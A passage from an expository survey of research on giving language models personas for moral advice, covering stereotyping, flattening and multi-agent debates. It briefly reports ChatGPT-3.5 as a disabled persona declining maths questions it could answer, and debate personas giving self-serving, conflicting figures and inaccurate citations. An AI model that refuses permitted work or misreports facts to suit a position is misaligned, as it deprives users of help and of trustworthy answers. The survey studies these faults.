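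Their own method instead creates lasting differences between personas by giving each one a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities and, unless it follows politics closely, some departures from its party's positions. For example, a strong Democrat may be somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate policy. With these additions, personas switched sides in 7% of cases, and the correlations between issues were closer to those found in people than under any other method of similar reliability. When the researchers replaced the additions with hobbies and daily routines in the same format, the error in the correlations rose from 1.68 to 2.10, compared with a difference of 1.10 between two samples of real people.

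Qraitem and colleagues likewise found that disagreement between fictional characters came from stated positions rather than varied biographies. Both methods require the researcher to name each issue on which a persona should depart from its group. This method was less successful with GPT-6.1 Sol. After the researchers matched each party's overall answers to survey data, a simple instruction to hold mixed views did better.

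### Fidelity and polarisation

A model that follows each persona more closely doesn't produce a more realistic population. Xiao and colleagues measured persona fidelity as the rank correlation between a trait's level in the prompt and the persona's score for that trait on the personality test. In the five models with a correlation above 0.9, personas prompted with high and low levels of a trait scored 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d).

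The researchers compare these gaps with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the personas were grouped by the same trait that the test measures. If human scores follow a bell curve, people in the top third and bottom third of a trait are about 4.1 standard deviations apart by the same measure. The gaps in the five models are larger still, so these models do polarise their personas.

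Part of the conflict between fidelity and diversity comes from how the researchers measure fidelity. A rank correlation reaches 1 only if all the personas with the same assigned level get the same score, so any difference among them lowers the measured fidelity. Similarly, in a moral test, ten utilitarian personas who all reject Dana's lie for the same reason could score perfectly on fidelity, even though actual utilitarians would disagree about her case.

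Low fidelity is no remedy. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest correlation, 0.41, and the smallest gap, 1.1, but it also had the lowest coverage.

Extra training on personas didn't restore the missing variety on the personality test. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on literary characters, had lower coverage than the original model (0.16 versus 0.47), a lower effective number of options (1.36 versus 3.36) and lower fidelity (0.80 versus 0.92). In the Qwen3-32B family, coverage dropped from 0.64 to 0.56 after persona fine-tuning, and to 0.38 in a model that also had reinforcement learning. The middle model is the researchers' own approximation of an intermediate stage, so the three scores don't exactly track one model's training.

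On the moral scenarios, models with the same training gave a wider range of answers. The effective number of options rose from 2.99 to 4.27 in the Llama pair, and from 1.83 to 1.95 and then 3.21 in the Qwen family. Persona training therefore doesn't always narrow the answers, but without repeated runs it is unclear whether the wider range reflects more moral outlooks or noise.

### Three ways a persona can be shallow

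Researchers often call personas shallow, which can mean that a model uses few of the assigned attributes, changes its style but not its verdict, or changes its verdict without giving reasons that fit the persona. A persona can be shallow in only one of these ways.

The best-supported explanation is that models use only some of a persona's attributes. In political surveys, party leaves the other attributes with little influence, and adding attributes can make a model's internal representations of different personas more similar. In the moral scenarios, four particular attributes had little effect on a numerical rating. Those results don't show which of the other 22 the models used, or whether a sensible person would have used them.

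Some evidence suggests that a persona can change a model's style without changing its verdict. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes characters that ran on the same model and differed only in their persona text. Their tone and humour varied sharply, but the paper warns that two such characters can feel distinct "while giving substantially the same advice". Qwen3-4B may show the same pattern in moral judgments, since its personas wrote different self-introductions but mostly agreed about whom to blame. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes fine Victorian prose but puts meat in a vegetarian's shopping basket. A model's claim to be the character also doesn't establish how it will answer. *Personascope*, a project that measures how deeply models adopt personas, found that nearly identical claims of identity can accompany very different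 answers to value-laden questions.

Even the differences in style between personas are limited. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network on several open models. From word choice alone, they could identify the model behind a post 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. Identifying the model was the easier task, because there were only five models, while chance accuracy for personas was about 2%. Still, the result shows that different personas on one model share a recognisable way of writing.

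None of these studies establishes whether verdicts change without matching reasons. Xiao and colleagues collected only numerical responses to the moral scenarios. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* found that conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberal ones put more on care and fairness. Those values fit the labels, but the study didn't test whether they produced the verdicts. The endorse-or-reject prompts in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* could test this directly, but someone would also have to judge whether the reasons are actually based on the assigned value. Some systems use a second model for this.

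Measures based on verdicts can also miss useful variety. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026), three personas reached the same stated position by different reasoning. One started from tolerance for risk and another from what makes a life coherent. Their effective number of options would be one, because they gave the same answer. If ten personas tell Dana not to lie, but one mentions the rival applicant and another suggests a truthful reference that explains the missed rent, she has learned more than she would from ten ratings that varied only by chance.

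## When a persona becomes a stereotype

Dana may want to hear from a blind tenant or a conservative landlord, in case they notice something she has missed. But naming a group can change a model's answer without making it more like the answers of people in that group. The model may instead repeat what outsiders say about the group, or exaggerate how it differs from others.

### How a group label produces a stereotype

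*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces part of the problem to who writes the training text. People seldom state their race or disability when they write about something else. Online text that contains the words "blind person" is often about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. A persona prompt that uses those words therefore draws on descriptions from outside the group. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

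To test this explanation, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States. Some answered questions as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which answers four models' personas resembled more. On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in American society today, the personas were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The result for White people fits the explanation, because White Americans rarely mention their own race, while other people do. On political questions, the effect mostly disappeared for White personas but remained for the other two groups.

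Political labels may work differently, since many people write openly as liberals or conservatives. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared how eight models internally associated concepts when they adopted liberal and conservative personas. The differences between the personas were similar across models, and they correlated with the differences between word associations learned from liberal texts and those learned from conservative texts. Political personas may therefore draw partly on what partisans write. However, correlations don't show whether the models exaggerate the differences.

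Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, explain exaggeration with an idea from psychology. A trait a is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

R(a) = P(a | group) / P(a | comparison group).

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, more than five times the worldwide rate of under 2%. This makes red hair highly representative of the Irish, although about 90% of them don't have it. Someone who confuses "representative" with "typical" will greatly overestimate how many Irish people have red hair.

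To measure exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues assume that a model's estimate for one group moves away from the other group's true average:

estimate = (1 + γ) × own average − γ × other group's average.

Suppose Republicans average 4 on loyalty, Democrats average 3, and γ is 0.6. The same rule then gives estimates of 4.6 for Republicans and 2.4 for Democrats, so a real gap of 1 point becomes 2.2 points.

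The researchers asked six models to predict the two parties' answers to the MFQ and compared the predictions with data from 919 people. The average γ was positive for five of the models, ranging from 0.02 for Llama 2 to 0.90 for Qwen2.5, though γ varied widely within each model. On a survey of political issues, the average γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. People who guessed the parties' positions on the same issues also exaggerated, but less (0.44). These human guesses are an important comparison because the researchers asked voters for their own positions but asked the models for the party's. A party can be more extreme than its voters, so some of the models' apparent exaggeration may be accurate.

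These models were predicting answers rather than playing personas, but models that did play personas showed a similar overshoot when given the conservative biographies that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues wrote.

### Caricature, flattening and lost competence

A stereotyped persona can go wrong in several ways. Suppose Dana asks a model to answer as a blind tenant. The persona may be a caricature that talks about blindness instead of giving advice about the reference. It may be flattened, so that every blind tenant the model plays gives nearly the same advice. It may also lose competence, for example by misunderstanding the missed rent or declining to answer because of its disability. Three early studies looked at these faults.

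Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured caricature in forum comments and interview answers that GPT-4 wrote as 15 personas. They first trained a classifier to distinguish each persona's replies from those of an unspecified "person", which it could do better than chance for every persona. That isn't enough to show caricature, because groups can have different views. The researchers therefore also measured whether a reply was about the topic or about the persona's identity:

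exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic).

Here s is the reply's position on a scale from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. The other two values are the positions of replies given a topic but no persona, and a persona but no topic. If those are −0.2 and 0.3, a reply at 0.1 scores 0.6, so it is closer to the persona talking about itself than to an ordinary comment on the topic.

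In the forum comments, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, which suggests that Dana should describe Luis's case instead of asking whether lying is wrong. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Female personas scored low, but one comment GPT-4 wrote as a woman, with no set topic, praised a new vacuum cleaner.

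*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave models 19 personas and tested them on 24 sets of questions, in subjects from chemistry to ethics. ChatGPT-3.5 scored about a third lower when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. It declined to answer in 58% of the cases it got wrong as a disabled person, sometimes claiming that its disability prevented it from doing maths. When asked directly, it denied that disability affects mathematical ability. Telling it to avoid stereotypes hardly helped, but giving the persona relevant expertise did, as in "a physically disabled historian".

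The persona instructions may have contributed to these results. One instruction was to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which could lead the model to guess what a disabled person knows. On questions about moral scenarios, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 27% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. Gupta and colleagues argue that no persona has a good reason to score lower on any of the tests. Their argument is convincing for chemistry, but a persona with different moral views could lose marks on ethics without reasoning any worse.

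Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson measured flattening by collecting 100 replies per group to each question. By nearly every measure, the models' replies varied less than people's. Non-binary personas, for instance, kept describing how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns, while one human participant described using two sets of pronouns. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its replies incoherent before their meanings became as varied as people's.

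The researchers also found that demographic personas weren't needed to widen the range of replies in any of the four models. Personas based on hobbies and pets, personality types or star signs produced at least as wide a range. One measure overstated the benefit of the hobby personas, because GPT-4 often mentioned the hobbies in its replies. But the result still favours leaving out demographic labels when the aim is to elicit a wider range of considerations.

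Developers have replaced all the models in these three studies. Some evidence from a different task suggests that newer models still rely on stereotypes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how often 12 recent models drew unsupported conclusions about their users. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, and it was higher for the first group in every model.

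### How the wording affects stereotyping

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested whether the wording of a persona prompt changes how much a model stereotypes. The prompts they reviewed, from 47 papers, differed mainly in how they assigned the role to the model and how they signalled the persona's identity.

| Choice | Version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role format | Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman" |
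| Role format | Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman" |
| Role format | Interview | An interviewer asks about gender and race, and the persona answers |
| Identity cue | Name | "Ms. Hernandez" |
| Identity cue | Explicit label | "a Hispanic woman" |
| Identity cue | Label with category | "a person of gender 'female'" |

Combining the three formats with the three cues gives nine kinds of prompt. The researchers tried two wordings of each on five open models (two from Llama 3, two from OLMo-2 and one from Gemma 3). The personas covered 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. The models wrote self-descriptions and short social media biographies as each persona, with 100 replies per prompt.

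The researchers measured stereotyping in several ways. They counted "marked" words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of a reference group (White personas for race, male personas for gender). They trained a classifier to guess a persona's group after removing the words that named the group, since high accuracy would mean that the groups wrote in distinctive ways. They also measured how much the texts within a group varied in meaning, and how often a persona answered an English prompt in another language.

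Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least variety, and Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did badly. The marked words included "resilience" and "strength" for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-White groups. Up to 10.5% of the texts generated with Hispanic personas were in a language other than English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group.

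Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models and generally more varied texts. They also reduced the share of Black personas described in terms of resilience. Switching to other languages nearly disappeared, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where Hispanic personas still switched in 12.6% of texts when the interview stated their identity explicitly.

These measures count differences between groups as a fault, so a model that ignored the persona completely would score very well on most of them. Lutz and colleagues defend this approach by noting that there is little evidence that race and gender alone make real people's self-descriptions distinguishable. But the approach can't show whether names make a persona more accurate or just make the group harder to recognise. Names can fail as cues, as when the researchers used the surname Jeanbaptiste to suggest a Black American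 and one model generated a history enthusiast from Paris.

Their survey test helps to separate these possibilities, because the groups' answers should differ. The models answered 100 opinion questions as members of eight groups, and the researchers compared their answers with those of real Americans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the group. When the prompt used names instead, the distance was 0.14 in all three formats.

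For that model, the interview format reduced stereotyping and improved accuracy, while names reduced stereotyping but did not improve accuracy. One possible reason is that people state their own race or gender in interviews, so the format may resemble text from members of the group. Lutz and colleagues didn't test moral dilemmas, but the format is easy to try. Dana could present the tenant's background as answers the tenant has already given to an interviewer.

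Even with a better format, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B matched people's answers less well than random choice did. Llama was often right about a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%, leaving almost none for the minority's answers.

### Whether personas disagree where people do

If personas represent groups accurately, the groups that disagree most in real life should also be furthest apart in the model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions, and the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas. They defined groups by up to four attributes, such as age, education and religion, and measured how far apart each pair's answers were. They kept the pairs with the largest human disagreements, turned both groups into personas and measured the distance between the personas' answers. Finally, they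 calculated the correlation between the two sets of distances:

ρ = corr(D_human, D_model).

A value of 1 would mean that the model's distances rose exactly in line with people's, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Model | OpinionQA | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-72B, base | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.29 |
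| Llama 3.2 90B, base | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, instruction-tuned | −0.26 | −0.30 |

No model did well, and the larger ones did worse. On the Moral Machine, pairs of groups that disagreed more among people tended to disagree slightly less in most models. This may be because the models put the largest differences between the wrong groups. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's largest gap on these dilemmas was between conservatives and progressives, although real conservatives and progressives barely differ on them.

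The low correlation doesn't establish Bhattacharyya and colleagues' conclusion that the models flatten human disagreement. Suppose every selected pair of human groups has a distance between 0.40 and 0.45. A model could keep every pair about that far apart and still have a correlation near 0, because the human distances hardly vary. Selecting only the most divergent pairs makes this problem likely. It also favours pairs that look far apart by chance, especially if a group defined by four attributes contains few respondents. The results show that these personas are a poor guide to which groups disagree most. To show flattening, the researchers would have to compare the sizes of the human and model distances and include pairs of groups that mostly agree.

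### Whether personas share a group's reasons

A persona could match a group's answers for reasons that nobody in the group would give. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) therefore compared both labels and reasons. They used existing datasets in which people had labelled texts and highlighted the words that led them to each label. Two of the datasets, one of film reviews and one of commonsense questions, had separate answers from six groups of annotators: younger and older people who were Black, Hispanic or White.

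GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Medium and Qwen3-32B did the same tasks as 12 matching personas, such as a 25-year-old White man, and with no persona. The researchers measured the overlap between the highlighted words as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's words that the annotators also chose, and R is the share of the annotators' words that the model found. If the annotators highlighted four words and the model highlighted five, including three of theirs, P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

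Giving a model a persona did not significantly improve its match with the labels or highlighted words of the persona's own group. For GPT-OSS and Mistral, most differences from the answers without a persona were too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3 became significantly worse in some cases. The persona that best matched a group wasn't always the one with that group's attributes. With or without personas, the models' highlighted words were closest to those of older White annotators.

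The 12 personas also agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was between 0.84 and 0.98 for labels and between 0.63 and 0.89 for highlighted words. This may be partly because the tasks were easy. People of different ages and backgrounds have little reason to disagree about whether a film review is positive, so adding a persona is unlikely to change the label.

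Personas had larger effects on a third dataset, in which the models classified social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. Eleven of 21 personas significantly improved Mistral's labels, while 16 made Qwen3's worse. No persona significantly improved any model's choice of which words to highlight. The dataset doesn't record the annotators' backgrounds, so it can't be used to test whether a persona's answers matched those of the group it represented. Mistral's gains may have had little to do with identity, since its average error fell from 0.72 to 0.55 with both an atheist persona and a "not lonely" one. Both personas reduced Mistral's tendency to overstate how harmful posts were.

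The models' written reasoning sometimes shows stereotyping. One post joked that white South Africans look corporate even in swimming costumes. Answering as someone without formal education, GPT-OSS wrote "I ain't never been to school much". As a right-wing person, it called the post normal. Before answering as a left-wing person, it wrote that this perspective was "likely sensitive to racism and stereotyping", and then called the post offensive. Here the model based its verdict on an assumption about the group. A list of highlighted words wouldn't show this, so anyone checking a persona's reasons should read the full explanation where one is available.

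### The dilemma of group cues

Weak demographic cues in a persona often add little moral variety. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models judged a case of whistleblowing, and telling them to answer as people who differed in age, gender or student status made little difference. Several models' ratings were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for change. In the relationship conflicts that Xiao and colleagues used, political ideology also explained almost none of the variation. Strong cues do change answers, as religion did for ratings of tradition, but the change may follow a stereotype.

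The dilemma is real but not absolute. A stereotype can be right about the direction of a difference but wrong about its size. If religious people care more about tradition on average, a persona that reflects this is mistaken only if it exaggerates the gap or portrays all believers as alike. Lutz and colleagues' results also suggest that a prompt can state a person's group and still reduce stereotyping, at least with some models.

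Another option is to ask the model about a group without asking it to play a member. Bang and colleagues cite a finding by Meister and colleagues that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulate it. Dana could ask what blind tenants disagree about when they apply for flats. The reply can include several positions instead of the single one a persona would express. The description could still come from outsiders, so she would need to check any claim about what blind tenants believe.

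### Caricatures of ethical theories

Building personas from values or ethical theories instead of group labels avoids some of the stereotyping. Utilitarians, for example, have written a great deal in defence of their own view, so a model doesn't have to rely on outsiders' accounts of it. But a model can still exaggerate the features that distinguish a theory from its rivals.

Suppose 30% of utilitarians would tell Dana to lie, compared with 3% of everyone else. That advice would be ten times as common among utilitarians, which makes it highly representative of them, although 70% would advise against lying. A caricatured utilitarian would recommend the lie every time, and a caricatured deontologist would recite that lying is wrong without considering whether Dana could decline to give a reference.

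Researchers also oversimplify moral theories. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) criticises a benchmark that tests deontology through moral rules, utilitarianism through how pleasant a situation is, and virtue ethics through character traits. All three considerations can matter in each kind of theory. Rule utilitarians, for example, follow moral rules but choose them by their consequences. The theories differ in which consideration justifies the others. Nokhiz and colleagues describe deontologists as reasoning coldly and without emotion, which is a stereotype of people who hold the theory and not part of the theory.

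There is some evidence that models oversimplify philosophers too. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) surveyed simulated physicists and philosophers of science about how science relates to reality. Their average views were close to those of real physicists and philosophers and reflected differences between the professions, but individual simulated respondents could be a poor match for real ones. The paper suggests, as a provocation, that machines may be better philosophers than people if philosophical positions are judged by their coherence. But Bang and colleagues cite Shi and Haupt (2026), who found that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated. A persona can therefore seem coherent because the model has left out the unusual combinations of views that real philosophers hold.

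None of this directly measures how much models caricature ethical theories when they give moral advice. Cheng and colleagues' method could be adapted for the purpose, by checking whether a utilitarian persona's reply to Dana is closer to a discussion of her case or to a general statement of utilitarianism. In the meantime, a more precise prompt should reduce the risk:

> Answer as a rule utilitarian. An act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most welfare if people generally accepted them. Explain where another utilitarian might disagree with you.

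The definition explains how the theory justifies its rules, so the model is less likely to fall back on a slogan. Asking for disagreement guards against flattening, though the model may still invent a weak opponent.

Theory personas also can't provide everything Dana might have wanted from a group. A rule utilitarian can explain why reliable references matter, but the theory doesn't cover how landlords treat a tenant who admits to missed rent. Someone who has made that admission may know, but a demographic persona could easily make up an answer.

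## Combining personas in one response, a vote or a debate

Suppose Dana chooses four personas to advise her about the reference: a utilitarian who weighs the effects of this one lie, a deontologist, Luis and the landlord. She can ask for all four answers in one reply, send four separate prompts, or let the personas read and answer each other. These arrangements differ in what each persona has read before it answers, which affects how much she can learn if the personas agree.

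### One reply, separate calls or an exchange

A single reply takes only one call and lets the personas respond to each other's points. But the model writes the landlord's answer last, with the other three already in its context, so it may give him something new to say or soften his position to fit theirs. Reversing the order in one more call is a simple way to check for this.

Dana could also let the model choose the personas. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes prompts that have the model list speakers suited to the task. The list may include people she had forgotten, but if it leaves out the rival applicant, no persona will speak for him. Because distinct personas can still reason alike, the survey also describes giving each a different method of reasoning.

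With separate calls, each persona gets only its own prompt and the question. Dana can repeat each call to see how stable the answer is. But the personas don't respond to each other's objections. The landlord persona may say that he needs to know about the missed rent, and nothing prompts the Luis persona to reply.

Reading the personas' answers side by side keeps all their reasons, while a vote discards the reasons and its result depends on which personas are on the panel. A summary keeps some of the reasons but may understate the disagreement. A model that summarises or judges the answers also introduces its own values. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) therefore makes the judge's ethical framework an explicit setting that researchers can vary.

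Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose a more elaborate method, the Automated Moral Parliament. Delegates for different ethical theories each write an answer. Every answer then passes through the other delegates, who rewrite it to suit their own theories while trying to keep it acceptable to the rest. Finally, each delegate scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest weighted total wins:

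S(A) = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(A),

where sⱼ(A) is the score from theory j and wⱼ is the user's degree of belief in that theory. Suppose Dana gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.5, deontology 0.3 and virtue ethics 0.2. If they score the lie at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, its total is 0.54. A truthful reference that explains the missed rent might score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, for a total of 0.70, and win although it isn't the utilitarian's first choice.

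Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not whether rewriting produces good compromises. Giving chatbots 40 scored examples cut their error on 20 new answers by 57.3% compared with giving them none, which shows that examples help a model imitate human scorers.

In a debate, personas respond to each other's objections and can reach a compromise that none would have proposed alone. However, their answers are no longer independent. *More Is Not More* (2026) limits this problem by having five personas first answer alone, then discuss the question for two more rounds. The first round preserves an independent answer from each persona, so a reader can see which personas later changed their positions.

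### Plurals, a toolkit for all three

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library for building such arrangements from three components. An Agent is a language model with a task and, optionally, a persona. A Structure determines which Agents see whose answers. A Moderator summarises the result.

The library offers four Structures. In an Ensemble, Agents answer separately. In a Chain, each Agent reads earlier answers, and the user can reshuffle the order on every cycle. In a Debate, two Agents take turns. In a Graph, the user draws one-way links between Agents, which can give one Agent more influence without giving it more votes. In one example, a human resources manager, a public relations officer and a new employee all read a woman's comments on an email about a workplace incident before writing their own. Dana could send the rival applicant's answer to all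 her other personas in the same way.

"Combination instructions" tell an Agent how to use what it has read, for instance by favouring rational arguments or by valuing storytelling. Twenty crowdworkers read pairs of debate replies and matched each reply to its instruction with 89% accuracy. The instructions clearly change how Agents argue, but the test didn't cover whether they also change their conclusions.

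Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested whether simulated focus groups write more appealing proposals than a single prompt does. Conservatives preferred the focus group's proposal for a solar-panel company in 88% of choices. Liberals preferred its charter school proposals in 69% of choices and its homeless shelter proposals in 66%. In the two experiments with liberals, three personas criticised a draft and another Agent revised it, while the competing text was not revised this way. Criticism from Agents without personas might have worked equally well. Appeal is also a different aim from moral range, since a proposal can win people over by leaving out the considerations against it.

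### ADEPT and the ventilator debates

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, used the ADEPT system to test how a panel's membership affects its decision. A template defines each persona in eight fields: name, core principle, theoretical approach, typical questions, decision criteria, style of argument, forbidden moves and sources. In Dana's case, a deontologist's forbidden moves might include justifying a lie by its results.

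The panel's task was to advise a regional health service in England that expected 58 patients to need ventilators within 72 hours but had only 32. It had four policies to choose from:

1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess them every 48 hours, and allow staff to move a ventilator to someone else if a patient's outlook worsens.
2. Rank patients by their chance of survival. If several tie for the last ventilator, draw lots, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and front-line health workers.
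3. Allocate once by chance of survival, and never withdraw a ventilator for another patient's benefit.
4. Follow the first policy, but add a point for essential workers.

OpenAI's o3 model played all six personas. They made opening statements, wrote rebuttals, and then voted by secret ballot, giving their reasons. Zohny ran one debate, then replaced two of the personas and ran a second. The table shows which policy each persona voted for.

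| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | 2 | 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | 1 | 2 |
| Consequentialist | 1 | 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | 2 | 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | 2 | absent |
| Care ethicist | 2 | absent |
| Deontologist | absent | 3 |
| Legal arbiter | absent | 2 |

Policy 2 won by four votes to two both times, but with different supporters and arguments. The first panel's majority stressed discrimination, the sanctity of life and patients' trust. On the second panel, the legal arbiter argued that English law did not support withdrawing treatment from one patient to help another. The consequentialist now counted lawsuits, trauma among staff and lost public trust as harms. According to the paper's abstract, the swap changed the final positions of all four continuing personas, but only three changed their votes. The disability-rights advocate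 chose policy 2 both times.

The winning policy didn't change, but opinion shifted on the main dispute, which was whether to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Policy 2 doesn't mention this practice, but the personas read it as forbidding it. On that reading, the first panel rejected reallocation by four votes to two, and the second rejected it unanimously. Policies 2 and 3 would also give most ventilators to the same patients, because the lottery only breaks ties for the last ventilator.

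The consequentialist's figures are a reason for caution. In the first debate, it estimated that reallocation would save six to nine more people than fixed allocation. In the second, it estimated that giving up reallocation would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%. These estimates conflict, because losing six people would be a loss of about 10% even if all 58 patients would otherwise have lived. Zohny calls the revised reasoning "adaptively convenient" and also found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately. The considerations raised in the debates, such as trauma among staff, may still be useful to a real committee, which can check them without relying on the numbers.

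Each panel debated only once, so the changed votes could be due to chance, especially at a temperature of 0.7. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about the experiment, says the nurse switched once the legal adviser had explained the consequences. But no persona voted before the discussion, so the nurse in the second debate may have favoured policy 2 from the start. Running each panel 20 times, with a private vote before the opening statements, would separate chance and initial preference from persuasion. Replacing one persona at a time would show which new persona affected the votes.

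### Which personas persuade

The second half of *Synthetic Socratic Debates* tests persuasion on a larger scale. Pairs of personas that had given conflicting ratings of blame argued for up to five rounds. They rated the case again after each turn, and the debate ended early if their ratings became similar.

Identifying the persuasive personas requires two measures. The consensus rate is the share of debates that end in agreement. The self-alignment rate is the share of those agreements that match the persona's own starting answer. A persona that always gave in would have a consensus rate of 100% and a self-alignment rate of 0%.

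Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, and those on the libertarian left were especially likely to keep their own answer. Authoritarian personas debated longer and agreed less. Open and agreeable personas also agreed often, but partly by giving in. When a debate ended in agreement, personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to prevail.

These patterns resemble some findings about people, but they don't show that the winning arguments were better. A model that has been told its character is agreeable may concede for that reason alone. In GPT-4o, the libertarian left was also the ideological group whose initial ratings were closest to the default answer, so it could have succeeded partly because the model was returning to its default. Dana should leave personality traits out of her personas unless they matter to the case, because an "agreeable" landlord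 could concede regardless of the arguments.

The probability the models gave to their chosen rating also rose during the debates in every persona group, whether or not the rating had changed. Higher confidence after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the arguments improved the answer.

### Who speaks first

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) examined the effect of debate without personas. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 Reddit dilemmas that had divided human commenters. In synchronous debates, two models gave verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds.

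| Pair | Agreed in round one | Revised their first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The revision rates are shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, including those where the models agreed at once and had nothing to revise. Most of the agreements reached through debate were one-sided. When Claude and GPT debated a dilemma, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT about 9%. When GPT and Gemini debated, GPT changed its verdict about 1% of the time and Gemini 89%.

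GPT behaved very differently when the models took turns within each round. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with only about 40% when GPT spoke first. In the researchers' statistical model, one earlier speaker's verdict multiplies GPT's odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2. If GPT would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time, it would choose it about 70% of the time after another model had done so. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude.

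So GPT deferred to others before it had given its own view and hardly changed that view afterwards. This may explain why reversing the order made no significant difference in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, where both personas had already given a rating on their own. That test also measured only confidence and the rate of agreement, which might not show whether speaking first helped a persona to win.

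Some of the revised verdicts may be random variation. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked the models again without a debate, Claude's verdicts differed from its first-round verdicts in 22% to 29% of dilemmas, and GPT's in 13% to 15%. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain why Claude changed 83% of its contested verdicts when debating GPT, but verdicts on contested dilemmas are probably the least stable. Asking Claude about those dilemmas again without showing it GPT's argument would give a fairer baseline.

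Telling the models to concentrate on convincing their opponent also made them agree less often. The share of debates without agreement rose in every pairing, from 9.4% to 18.4% for Claude and GPT.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found much less movement. Participants kept their initial option through a complete debate in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, even when the prompt told them to disagree. Combining model families changed what participants said but not which option they held. Debate results vary so much between models and formats that a panel's designer has to measure persuasion instead of assuming it. The paper suggests giving participants different information but didn't test this. In Dana's case, the designer could tell only the Luis persona why he lost his job, and only the landlord persona how many people want the flat.

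### A different model for each value

If one model gives every persona the same leaning, using several models might restore disagreement. Sela (2026) tested this in *Preserving Disagreement* with a system called the AI Council, which ran 120 deliberations, half on child welfare and half on urban housing. In each, three "champions" each argued for one policy and criticised the others. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the three policies without seeing each other's rankings. Each evaluator had an assigned value, such as security, pragmatism or simplicity.

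In 25 runs on each topic, Mistral-7B played every part. In the other 35, each of the seven evaluators ran on a different small model. Sela measured first-choice concentration, which depends on m, the number of votes for the leading policy:

C = (m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3).

A unanimous vote gives 100%, and a split of three, two and two gives about 14%. (The formula printed in the paper rounds 7/3 down to 2, but this version matches the paper's reported scale.)

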